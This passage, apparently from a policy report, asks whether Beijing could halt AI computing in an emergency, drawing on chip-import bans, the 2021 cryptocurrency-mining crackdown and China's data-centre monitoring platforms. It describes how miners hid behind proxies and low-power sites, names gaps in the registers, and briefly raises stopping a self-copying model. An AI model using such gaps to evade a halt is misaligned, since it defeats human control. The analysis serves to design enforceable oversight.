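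The state rarely owns the companies it steers. Cheng and Lim calculate that it holds an average of 6.17% of the shares in 15 firms that Beijing has named "AI national champions", including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, and none in ten of them. Officials get some influence through board seats and "golden shares", stakes of around 1% that carry special rights such as a veto over investment plans or senior appointments. A fund under the CAC has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. A boardroom veto could help Beijing block a planned training run, but it is too slow for an emergency.

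Local officials also relax national rules for companies they want to keep. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads before China had a national law on who was liable for accidents, and by 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there. Meituan, a delivery company, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 and got formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. Companies also try to build good relations with local leaders. Cheng and Lim cite research which found that, between 2007 and 2018, Chinese firms spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed.

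These habits would make a city a poor enforcer against a favoured company, at least at first. But Cheng and Lim studied growth policies, where money is the obvious tool, not orders to shut down. Their finding that officials seldom use commands doesn't show that commands would fail. A city that supplies a data centre with cheap power, for example, can threaten to withdraw it.

Beijing could also promise to cover operators' losses during a halt. This would be cheap for small centres. The half-empty site outside the western city costs about 1.2 million yuan to run for two weeks. If all of the nearly 150 centres operating in late 2024 had similar costs, paying them to stay off for two weeks would have cost about 170 million yuan, or $26 million. Payment would do less to persuade a leading developer, which would worry more about losing ground to competitors than about its electricity bill.

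### Domestic chips in state-funded projects

In late 2025 Beijing issued guidance that new data centres with any state money must use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), a Reuters report in the Jakarta Post. Regulators told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips they had already installed, or to cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide on projects further along case by case.

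The order could affect many private companies. Reuters found that AI data-centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021 and that most Chinese data centres had received some state help with construction. Chinese chipmakers stood to gain, but developers who knew Nvidia's software were reluctant to switch. Local governments had opening dates to meet, but a project that gave up its Nvidia chips might have to wait for replacements because SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, was short of advanced production capacity.

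Some developers complied at once. Reuters reported that the directive had led to the suspension of some projects before construction began, including one in a north-western province where a private company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips. Compliance was easiest at this stage because no customer lost a service. Owners of half-built sites had more to lose, and the guidance left them room to negotiate. A local government whose project was 28% complete, for example, had an incentive to overstate its progress and report 31%.

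The evidence is thin for an order of this size. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who did not identify the regulators and did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide. Its reporters were working only weeks after the order, too soon to measure how widely officials had followed it. Reuters did not report how many projects removed chips, or whether any state telecoms carrier did so or won an exemption.

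The carriers probably had less room to bargain than other owners. The Party chooses their top executives, and MIIT has enlisted all three to link data centres into a national network that can sell spare computing. But they also have a commercial reason to keep Nvidia chips, because their cloud customers may prefer those chips. The carriers' close ties to Beijing are a reason to expect obedience, but not direct evidence of it.

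In November 2025, according to The Strategist, Beijing began to introduce electricity subsidies of up to 50% for data centres with Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work. The subsidies offset a cost that the order imposed. Beijing was evidently relying on incentives as well as discipline, even with projects it had helped to fund.

Market figures give only a rough idea of how far buying shifted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that Chinese companies supplied 41% of the roughly four million AI chips shipped to the domestic market in 2025. Nvidia still had 55%, down from the 95% it says it held before US sanctions. These figures cover private as well as state-funded buyers, and most of the year had passed before the guidance appeared. Washington also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed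 for the Chinese market, from April to July. It is therefore unclear from these figures how much of the shift was due to Beijing.

Of these orders, the instruction to remove installed chips came closest to a halt, because it meant undoing finished work. Even so, the sites were less than a third complete, and a chip removed from one data centre can still run in another. If owners sold the removed chips to smaller buyers, the order may have moved some computing to places that are harder for Beijing to find.

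### Private companies and Nvidia

Private internet companies had the strongest reasons to resist, because they badly wanted Nvidia's chips and could afford them. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, bought more of them in 2025 than any other Chinese company, trying to secure supplies before Washington could cut them off.

In August 2025 Chinese regulators asked companies to halt new orders for Nvidia's AI chips. Three months later they barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*, a Reuters story relaying an account by two ByteDance employees. If the employees were right, this restriction was tighter than a ban on purchases, because it also covered chips that ByteDance already owned but had not yet installed. It did not apply to existing data centres, so ByteDance had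 to change its plans for growth but could keep running the chips it had already installed.

Beijing checked for itself whether companies were complying. Wccftech's *China Escalates Crackdown on NVIDIA AI Chips*, citing the Financial Times, reports that customs officers began checking shipments for two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D. Customs had previously done little to block Nvidia's chips.

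Chinese AI companies then turned to the RTX 5090D V2 as a substitute, installing it in racks to train and run models. Nvidia had launched the graphics card for gamers and animators in August 2025. China stopped issuing import permits for it on 15 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, which also draws on the Financial Times. By then, companies had been able to import the card for up to nine months. The customs administration published no formal notice and gave no legal reason, so companies had to work out from refused permits what the government would allow.

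As the gaming card showed, companies can follow an instruction's wording and still defeat its purpose by using something the instruction doesn't name. Anyone drafting a halt order would face the same problem, because a company could relabel a training run as customer service. Beijing did close the gap once it chose to, but only after nine months, and an emergency might not allow that long.

In July 2026 Beijing relented a little. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still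 aiming for self-sufficiency.

By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each brought in about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That was about a tenth of what their US licences allowed. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington had licensed each buyer to purchase up to 100,000, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

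Beijing took 11 months to move from asking companies to stop buying American chips to approving limited purchases. During that time, its wish to replace American chips conflicted with its wish for competitive AI companies. A long halt would create a similar conflict, and the companies would have a much stronger case for relief because they would be losing computing they already had.

### The restrictions in late 2026

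By December 2026 Beijing was approving Nvidia imports case by case but had not told companies to stop using the Nvidia chips they already had. In September AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) relayed a report that MIIT had asked companies to declare planned purchases of another model, the RTX PRO 5500, and had told some it intended to approve their purchases. Reuters could not verify the report.

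Large imports of the H200 remained blocked. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters story, reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval to import them. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in storage amounted to about 600,000 H100e.

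The figure of 600,000 chips from Reuters's sources may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters, or buyers had not yet paid for much of the stock, or the sources overestimated it. Even a much smaller stockpile would show that Beijing could keep out chips that China's largest companies wanted and Washington had approved for sale. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why.

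The status of the reported bar on ByteDance is less clear. ByteDance's 10,000 H200s suggest that regulators relaxed it or made an exception, unless the company put the chips into existing data centres.

Companies remained interested in Nvidia chips despite Beijing's success at the border. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) on them in 2027, more than a year after regulators had asked companies to stop ordering them. The wider budget covered renting as well as buying, and Chinese developers had turned to overseas data centres to make up for the shortage at home.

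Tencent is considering moving as much as half of that budget to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Their immediate reason is a November 2026 US rule that restricts their access to Nvidia chips abroad. Orders from Beijing had not been enough to cause this shift while the companies had an alternative. They may struggle to spend the money at home, because Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand.

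### Building, buying and switching off

Orders to build data centres suit local officials' interests, and they tend to fail because officials build too much. Beijing can see that a data centre has been built, since it is a large building with a power connection, but may not learn for years whether anybody uses it. Local governments' enthusiasm for Eastern Data, Western Computing is almost no evidence of whether they would give up the same buildings if ordered to.

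Restrictions on buying are a harder test of compliance, because companies lose something they want. But they give Beijing two advantages that a halt order wouldn't. Customs officers can stop the goods at the border without the buyer's help, and a company obeys simply by not receiving a delivery. When the authorities withheld permits for the H200, the result didn't depend on the loyalty of ByteDance's executives.

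A halt order applies to chips already inside thousands of buildings, and somebody has to act at each one. The closest equivalent to stopping chips at customs would be to cut the electricity, which usually arrives through a few connections that the operator doesn't fully control. As at the border, Beijing would not need the operator's consent. At sites with their own generators, officials would also need to shut those down or stop their fuel. Cutting the power would be a crude measure wherever hospitals or banks shared the building.

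A company that must switch off its chips loses customers that day, while one that can't buy new chips grows more slowly. But a halt in a visible emergency would require companies to make sacrifices for days or weeks against a danger they might share, whereas industrial policy requires sacrifices for years in return for a distant national benefit.

None of these cases shows that Beijing can act across the whole industry as quickly as a halt would require. Beijing took about three years to seriously slow the building boom and up to nine months to block the gaming card. Neither was an emergency, so these delays don't predict how long a halt would take, but they do suggest that Beijing would be slow to notice if operators complied with an order without achieving its purpose.

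### Large companies and small centres

The purchase restrictions involved only a few companies. Washington had approved just ten Chinese buyers for the H200, and Chinese officials could ask each one how many chips it wanted and how it would use them. They could also call these companies about a halt. The approval process gives Beijing a record of recent purchases, but not of the much larger number of chips that companies bought before it began.

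China has thousands of data centres with local government backing. The NDRC could not negotiate with each one, so it dealt with small centres through general rules. Its ban on local government participation in small projects may have mixed effects on a future halt. A city with no money in a centre has less reason to protect it, but its officials may also know less about who runs it and what is inside.

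The number of sites alone wouldn't prevent a determined inspection campaign. MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by mid-2025, according to Malay Mail. If one team could visit two sites a day, 500 teams could visit all 7,000 in a week. The inspections during the 2008 Olympics suggest that China could find enough people. It would be harder to find enough inspectors who could recognise an AI server and tell whether it was running, and to send them back often enough to make sure it stayed off.

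If Beijing wanted to halt one very large training run, it could leave most small data centres until the second week, since a half-empty site in the west can't train a leading model by itself. But if it were trying to stop a model that copies itself, the idle servers at these small centres would be among the first places to check.

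## The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining as a test case

In May 2021 Beijing turned against cryptocurrency mining, and within about five weeks most mining in China had stopped. In mining, specialised machines called rigs compete to solve a mathematical puzzle by trial and error, and the winner receives new coins. Like AI computing, it needs buildings full of machines, a lot of cheap electricity and usually a friendly local government. Unlike the later restrictions on Nvidia chips, the ban required owners to switch off machines that were already running and earning money.

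Before the 2021 ban, China accounted for over 50% of world bitcoin mining, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026). Nearly 90% of China's mining took place in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan.

### Five weeks from statement to shutdown

The national instruction was a single phrase in the summary of a State Council financial stability committee meeting, which Vice-Premier Liu He chaired on 21 May. According to the State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), the meeting called for efforts to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin", among many other points about banks, bonds and the exchange rate. The summary sets no deadline and names no agency to enforce the instruction.

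Provincial governments wrote the orders that miners had to obey.

| Date in 2021 | Step | Days since the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | State Council committee calls for action against mining | 0 |
| 25 May | Inner Mongolia publishes eight measures against mining | 4 |
| 9 June | Xinjiang orders mining at industrial plants to stop | 19 |
| 12 June | Yunnan's energy bureau says it will cut miners' power | 22 |
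| 18 June | Sichuan orders power companies to cut miners off | 28 |
| 20 June | Deadline for 26 named companies in Sichuan | 30 |
| 27 June | Computing power of the world bitcoin network reaches its low | 37 |
| 24 September | NDRC publishes the national notice | 126 |

Inner Mongolia had already drafted a ban on new mines in February. Sichuan was slower and had been lenient towards miners, who bought its surplus hydropower in the rainy summer months. George and colleagues calculate that Sichuan and Yunnan hosted 63% of China's bitcoin mining in that season, so these two provinces, which acted last, probably had most of the running machines.

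Once Sichuan acted, it moved very fast. Ye and Feng's *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining* reports that a notice issued on a Friday ordered the provincial branch of State Grid, the state electricity company, to close 26 suspected mining companies by Sunday. Power companies had to check their other customers, cut off any miners immediately and report back within a week. The NDRC's provincial branch supervised the shutdown, tracked electricity use and reported daily. Around this time, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down* cited an estimate by the state-run Global Times that nine-tenths of the country's capacity had closed.

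Sichuan took 28 days to issue an order and allowed two days to carry it out. Officials didn't need miners to cooperate because they had a list of sites and controlled the power lines.

The NDRC and ten other agencies published detailed national rules only in September, in a joint notice. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice prohibited new mines, forbade power companies to supply miners and made the ban on new projects a criterion for assessing local governments. Existing mines were to close in stages and pay extra for electricity until they did. Most had already lost their power three months earlier, so Beijing evidently didn't need to settle the legal details before shutting them down.

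Local officials also had a reason to cooperate, because they expected the clampdown to help them meet mandatory targets for energy use, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). Beijing also considered mining nearly worthless to the economy. Neither advantage would apply to AI, so provinces might act more slowly on an AI halt than they did on the mining ban.

### The recorded zero

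The most widely used figures on the ban come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). In these figures, China's share of the bitcoin network's computing power (hashrate) was zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22.29% in September, and was 21.11% in January 2022, second only to the United States.

Most miners join pools, which combine their members' work and divide the rewards. The centre relies on several large pools to report where their members appear to be, based on internet addresses, so a miner in Sichuan who connects through a proxy server in Germany counts as German. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a single month. They thought it more likely that many had kept running behind foreign proxies and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. The pools in the sample also covered only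 32 to 38% of the network, according to George and colleagues.

The Cambridge figures allow a rough check on China's recorded share of zero in August. They imply that the whole network ran at about 121 exahashes per second (EH/s) in August and 137 in September. An exahash is a quintillion guesses at the puzzle. The total rose by 16 EH/s while recorded Chinese mining rose by 30, so recorded mining outside China fell by about 14. A real fall abroad is unlikely, because miners who had left China were setting up rigs there. If those 14 EH/s came from machines in China that the pools had counted as foreign, China's true share in August was at least 12%, and nearly half of the mining recorded in China in September was already running there the month before.

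Anyone can estimate the size of the whole network from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, without relying on internet addresses. It fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June, less than a third of its earlier peak. One day's figure is noisy, and this fall was larger than China's entire share, so it exaggerates the effect of the ban. But George and colleagues found that the total decline closely matched China's recorded hashrate before the ban. Nearly all the Chinese rigs probably shut down, though some for only a few weeks.

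George and colleagues also compared electricity use in the four mining provinces with use elsewhere in China, before and after the ban. In data running to July 2023, monthly consumption fell by an average of 1,170 gigawatt-hours per mining province, or about 5%. Across the four provinces, that equals a constant load of about 6.4 gigawatts, enough to run more than three million H100s. Four provinces are a small sample, but the result held when the researchers allowed for Covid restrictions and separate energy-saving warnings. Sichuan's consumption did not measurably fall. The researchers suggest that the province's many small dams may have supplied miners off the main grid, and that its early leniency may have contributed.

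### How mining came back

One industry insider told the South China Morning Post that miners who stayed in China after the ban hid their operations by using virtual private networks to disguise their location and by not drawing too much power at any one spot (*China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, 2022).

Provincial authorities caught some very small operations. Fortune (2021) reported that Jiangsu had traced about 4,500 internet addresses to illegal mining, a fifth of them at public institutions. The mining at these addresses used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kilowatts per address, less than a single modern rig draws. Investigators could find such small users because rigs have to keep contacting a mining pool. Shanghai relied more on self-reporting. In 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told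 data-centre operators to check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators that broke the pledge would face higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

These efforts did not prevent a large revival in mining. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate in October 2025 at 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, behind the United States and Russia. The data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20%, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). China's share of revenue at Canaan, a leading maker of mining rigs, also rose from 2.8% in 2022 to 30.3% in 2024. A source at a rig maker told Reuters that the glut of data centres and electricity was one cause of the revival.

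Electricity use is a better measure than network share of how far mining in China has recovered since the ban, because the network has grown and rigs have become more efficient. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, equates 1.3 gigawatts with about 100 EH/s. At that rate, China's 145 EH/s would need about 1.9 gigawatts, or 30% of the load that disappeared after the ban, though older rigs would need more.

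Harper was reporting on a December 2025 inspection that, according to an industry source, the central government had started. Early claims that it had taken 100 EH/s offline were too high. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared individual pools and found that cold weather in the United States explained much of the drop. The lasting loss in China was nearer 20 EH/s. Some miners may have switched off during the inspection and quietly restarted afterward, much as the coal mines in Zhou's account did. TheEnergyMag adds that the authorities seemed to have tolerated remote mines in Xinjiang as long as their owners avoided attention.

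In February 2026, nearly five years after Liu's meeting, eight agencies renewed the ban. Their notice also requires existing mining projects to close, according to the law firm Reed Smith. China's share had fallen to 12% by April, according to a Hashrate Index table reposted by fabiopempy (2026). Enforcement may have had little to do with that decline. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) describes a downturn that was pushing less profitable machines offline worldwide while investors moved money from mining to AI.

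A Chinese lawyer quoted by Reuters argued that the government cannot stop a profitable business. That may be true of a few rigs in a warehouse, but it is much less convincing for mines using hundreds of megawatts in Xinjiang, which a grid company or county government would almost certainly notice. Local tolerance explains mines of that size better than concealment does. The revival of mining is stronger evidence that Beijing eased enforcement than that strict enforcement would have failed.

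### Xiao Yi and the mine in Fuzhou

Xiao Yi became Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, in 2015. Two years later he led a delegation to Germany that arranged a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer" centre, which turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine (TechNode, 2021).

Yang (2023), in *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary*, gives the official version of what followed. In 2018 Beijing asked local governments to help mining companies leave the market. Xiao instead presented the company as a "big data" and "cloud computing" business. The company ran about 160,000 machines and used around 10% of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. Xiao told city departments to invent statistics and reclassify the company's power use, and he pushed agencies to give the company more than 2.4 billion yuan in loans, guarantees and other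 support. According to Shen (2023), in *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession*, the company would "put up a performance" on his instructions when officials came to inspect.

Party investigators opened a case against Xiao in May 2021, the month of Liu's meeting, and the Party expelled him that November. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison. The court found that he had supported mining companies from 2017 to 2021 and had separately taken about 125 million yuan ($17 million) in bribes since 2008 (Shen, 2023, *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*). The life sentence was for the bribes. He received six years for abuse of power (Prensa Latina, 2023), which appears to be the charge that covers the mining.

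Much of this comes from a televised confession that the Party's own investigators helped to produce, so the details may flatter them. Even so, the official account is embarrassing for Beijing. In it, a city leader hid a tenth of the city's electricity use for about three years while national policy was to close cryptocurrency mines. The electricity readings went through departments that answered to Xiao.

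His punishment would frighten other officials, although an official who sheltered a mine without taking bribes might expect a much lighter one. The case also can't show how often local protection succeeds, since court statements cover only officials who were caught.

### Mining rigs and AI clusters compared

| | Mining rigs | AI clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful unit | One machine of about 3 kilowatts | One server to run many existing models, but thousands of chips to train a leading one |
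| Fast links between machines | None; an ordinary internet connection is enough | Essential for large training runs, much less important for serving users |
| Ease of moving | A lorry can carry rigs to any site with power | Chips are portable, but a large site's power, cooling and cabling take months to rebuild |
| Visibility | Constant power use and regular contact with mining pools | Very high power use at large sites, but no contact with a shared network |
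| Number of owners | Many, down to individuals with one rig | A few large developers and thousands of smaller operators |
| Skilled staff | A few technicians | Scarce specialists for large training runs, far fewer people to run a finished model |

A large AI training run would be much easier to stop than a cryptocurrency mine. A miner who splits 10,000 rigs among 50 sheds loses almost no income, but a developer who scatters 10,000 AI chips the same way can no longer train a leading model efficiently. The few engineers who can manage such a run also mostly work for companies that Beijing knows well.

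Running an existing model for users has more in common with mining than training a new one does. One server can do useful work alone, and a small team can look after many servers. But a hidden AI service needs customers who can find it, and any of them might report it, whereas a miner can sell to a worldwide network without anyone knowing where the rigs are.

AI work is also easier to move than AI hardware. After the ban, miners had to ship their rigs, and George and colleagues found that Chinese exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose by 30% relative to exports of similar goods. By contrast, an AI developer can copy a model to another data centre over a network and leave the chips behind.

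An inspector who finds a room of bitcoin rigs can tell that it is a mine, because those machines are of little use for anything else. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so a room full of them would be little evidence of a violation unless the halt covered every use. Owners can also switch these chips between tasks very quickly. When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, abandoned mining in September 2022, many of its miners were using graphics processors, the same family of chips as the H100. George and colleagues estimate that about 30% of that computing power moved almost at once to other currencies.

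Beijing would also lack an outside measure of compliance. In June 2021 anyone could watch the bitcoin network shrink from day to day, but no public statistic tracks the total amount of AI computing in use.

### The first weeks of a halt

The mining ban suggests that Beijing could shut most large AI sites within days of naming them. Sichuan's power companies had a weekend to disconnect 26 businesses, and China's largest AI sites are no harder to find than those mines were. Most of the delay in 2021 came earlier, while provinces worked out how to respond to a vague phrase in a statement on financial policy. An emergency order that defined its targets, listed the sites and set a deadline would remove much of that delay. A province that valued its data centres might still stall, as Sichuan did.

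Beijing's control over small sites would be weak from the start. If China really had at least 12% of the world's bitcoin mining in August 2021, much of that mining was running in secret within about three months of Liu's meeting. Concealed AI computing would probably consist of scattered servers running existing models.

### The years after

Some AI computing would almost certainly return over several years. The mining ban has stayed in force, and Chinese courts refuse to enforce mining contracts, yet mining's electricity use appears to have recovered to about 30% of the amount the ban removed. The percentage could differ for AI. Secret training of leading models would recover less because it needs large sites and scarce staff. Smaller-scale use could recover more as the price of computing rose.

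The greatest long-term risk is a large remote site that local officials knowingly tolerate. Annual inspections would be unlikely to stop this, given how long Xiao's arrangements lasted.

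## What central regulators can count and monitor

Sichuan's power companies could disconnect 26 cryptocurrency mining companies in a weekend because officials had given them the names. To halt AI computing as quickly, Beijing would need a similar list of sites. Central agencies have several partial lists compiled for other purposes, but no national register of individual chips appears to exist. Since 2025 the agencies have also been building platforms that monitor data centres directly.

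### Licences, plans, purchases and power use

| Source | What it records | How often it changes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT licences | Companies that may sell data-centre services, and where | When MIIT issues or renews a licence, plus a yearly report | Clusters that companies keep for their own use; the number and type of chips |
| NDRC project reviews | Planned buildings and their expected customers | Once, before construction | Small or older projects; whatever owners install later |
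| Government procurement records | Purchases, sometimes with the model of chip | At each tender | Private purchases; chips that change hands later |
| Company reports | Energy use and other totals for a company or site | Usually once a year; daily on some city platforms | Small sites; anything a company hides |
| State telecoms networks | Connections and traffic at a building | Continuously | Work that stays inside the building |
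| Electricity meters | Power that a building uses | Up to continuously | What the power is for |

MIIT's licences cover the most sites. Malay Mail reported that they covered at least 7,000 computing centres by mid-2025. Inspectors could use the licences to find the companies responsible, but not to tell which centres have AI chips. Many probably have only ordinary servers.

The NDRC learns about projects before companies build them. If a company gets approval for 10,000 chips, installs 4,000 and later sells 1,000 of those, the NDRC's file will still show 10,000 unless it checks again.

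Procurement records give better information about hardware but cover only public buyers. Tencent's capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to China Securities Journal (2026). That is more than three times the state investment that Reuters found in procurement records for 2024. Not all of Tencent's spending went on AI, but private purchases on this scale barely appear in government tenders.

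Company reports can arrive long after the activity they cover. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization gave operators of the city's larger computing sites until 11 September 2026 to file energy reports for 2025. A cluster that started up in January 2025 could therefore have run for 20 months before that report was due. In Xiamen, a port city in the south-east, the computing platform's technical rules call for operators to report every day.

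The penalties for false reports are small. Under the national rules for digital-economy statistics, a company that files false data faces a fine of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), less than the price of one server with eight H100s. The Statistics Law, which a National Data Administration survey quotes, forbids officials to use returns that identify a company for anything except statistics. Leaders could set this rule aside in an emergency, but it normally keeps the returns away from inspectors.

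The state telecoms carriers have more current information. China Mobile's branch in Hubei province has 27 city-level data centres and manages idle machines that belong to other owners (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*). The branch assigns jobs to these machines through its own software, so it can see each one. At other companies' sites, a carrier sees only network traffic. It would probably notice if a popular chatbot went offline, because millions of users connect to it, but it could easily miss a training run, which exchanges most of its data inside the building.

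Computing centres can't easily hide their electricity use, but a meter reading doesn't show how much of it goes to AI. China's computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to a National Energy Administration report, which equals a constant load of about 19 gigawatts. At roughly two kilowatts per H100, including cooling, 1.6 million H100e would need 3.2 gigawatts, a sixth of that load. AI's true share is higher because Chinese chips use more power for the same work, but much of the electricity still goes to ordinary computing.

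### The official total

China reportedly had 1,590,000 petaflops (1,590 exaflops) of AI computing at the end of 2025, a figure usually traced to a speech by Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration. Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China's AI surge* (2026) places the speech at the China Development Forum on 23 March 2026. In an article on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website (2026), a China Mobile executive instead gave 1,590 exaflops as the combined size of the country's 42 large clusters.

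The agency's annual report, published in June, supports reading the 1.59 million petaflops as a national total. Xinhua's summary lists that figure separately from the 42 clusters and gives the precision as 16-bit. The executive's version, which attributes the whole total to the clusters, is also implausible. Each cluster would need the computing power of about 38,000 H100s on average, and Chinese sources describe them as clusters of ten thousand chips or more.

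An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. The official total is 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second, so the two possible conversions are:

- 16-bit: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100e
- 8-bit: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.8 million H100e

The higher result is correct because dividing a 16-bit total by an 8-bit speed would mix two units. The H100e compares chips by their 8-bit speed, but most AI chips, like the H100, run 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so comparing them at 16 bits gives nearly the same number of H100e.

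Earlier and later totals make the figure harder to trust. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports 788 exaflops for June 2025. According to *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026), the NDRC put the March 2026 total at 2.5 times that of a year earlier, which implies about 750 exaflops in March 2025. The latest figure, for June 2026, comes from *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (People's Daily, 2026).

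| Date | Official total (exaflops) | Millions of H100e, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 750 | 0.8 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 |

The total grew by roughly 35 exaflops in the second quarter of 2025 and then by 800 in six months. The 800-exaflop increase equals about 810,000 H100e, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made AI chips that ChinaTalk could count in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037 exaflops for 2025, according to 谷. New construction explains some of the jump, but officials probably also began counting machines they had previously missed. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision could also have inflated the total. However, MIIT's chief engineer treats the June 2025 and June 2026 figures as comparable and puts the growth between them at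 177%.

Outside analysts mostly add up chip sales, and ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, about 1.8 million H100e, is close to the official 1.6 million. The agreement may be a coincidence, because officials have not explained whether their total includes smuggled chips, companies' private clusters, or chips still in storage. It is also unclear which chip speeds they use. Nvidia often advertises twice the ordinary speed, which a chip reaches only when it can skip half the numbers in a calculation. If owners reported those speeds, the official total would overstate the number of chips.

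The total may come from chip shipments rather than a count of data centres. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) estimated the world's AI computing by adding up six years of chip shipments and multiplying by the average speed of a chip. If officials still use this method for China, their total could be accurate even if no one in Beijing knows where the chips are.

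### Two platforms for monitoring data centres

The National Data Administration, which comes under the NDRC, has a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen. MIIT backs a separate system, the China Computing Power Platform. During an emergency, someone would have to combine the two systems.

Staff at Pengcheng told Wang and Wu that their system shows in real time where computing is, how heavily it is loaded and how much is in use. By December 2025 it could monitor 857 exaflops (高, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*), or 54% of the official total. That share had risen to about 72% by March 2026 (CGTN, 2026). By August the system covered 1,450 exaflops (Yicai, 2026, *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻*), but this was only 66% of the June total. At least 735 exaflops, or about 740,000 H100e, therefore lay outside it. China plans to have 9,800 exaflops by 2030, so the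 system would have to grow to about four and a half times its August size to keep its share.

The platform seems to have started with the largest sites. It monitored 1,129 facilities, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), about a sixth of the number MIIT had licensed. Monitoring is easier because more than 80% of China's AI computing is in the eight national hubs. But the readings presumably come from operators' own systems, and a company could send false ones, which officials would need electricity data to detect.

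MIIT's platform had connected ten provincial systems by August 2025. In September 2026 the ministry announced unified nationwide monitoring, with all 31 provinces joining. A report carried by Xinhua acknowledged the problems the platform was meant to solve, including unclear counts of resources and slow monitoring. The chief engineer of CAICT said the country's computing could now be counted and its operation monitored. But two weeks later, China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) described the platform as still connecting the provinces.

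Connecting a province's platform also doesn't connect every data centre in the province. MIIT sees the data the province has collected, and local officials can omit or falsify some of it, as Xiao Yi did to protect the mine in Fuzhou.

Some published numbers would be useless during a halt. People's Daily gives a national utilisation rate of 71.4% for June 2026, but this may be the share of racks in use, which is how a glossary from Beijing's city government defines utilisation. If so, the rate would stay at 71.4% even if every AI chip in the country stopped working.

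### Joining the national computing network

The monitoring platforms are part of a project to build a national network through which customers could find and use computing anywhere in China. Under MIIT's action plan, a supplier registers its machines and gets a code that records their owner, industry, location, type and specifications. Each code identifies a pool of computing rather than an individual chip. The supplier also adapts its software to a common interface and connects through a gateway. Under the construction plan for the network's nodes, these gateways pass on information about machines and applications in real time. MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes by the end of June 2026.

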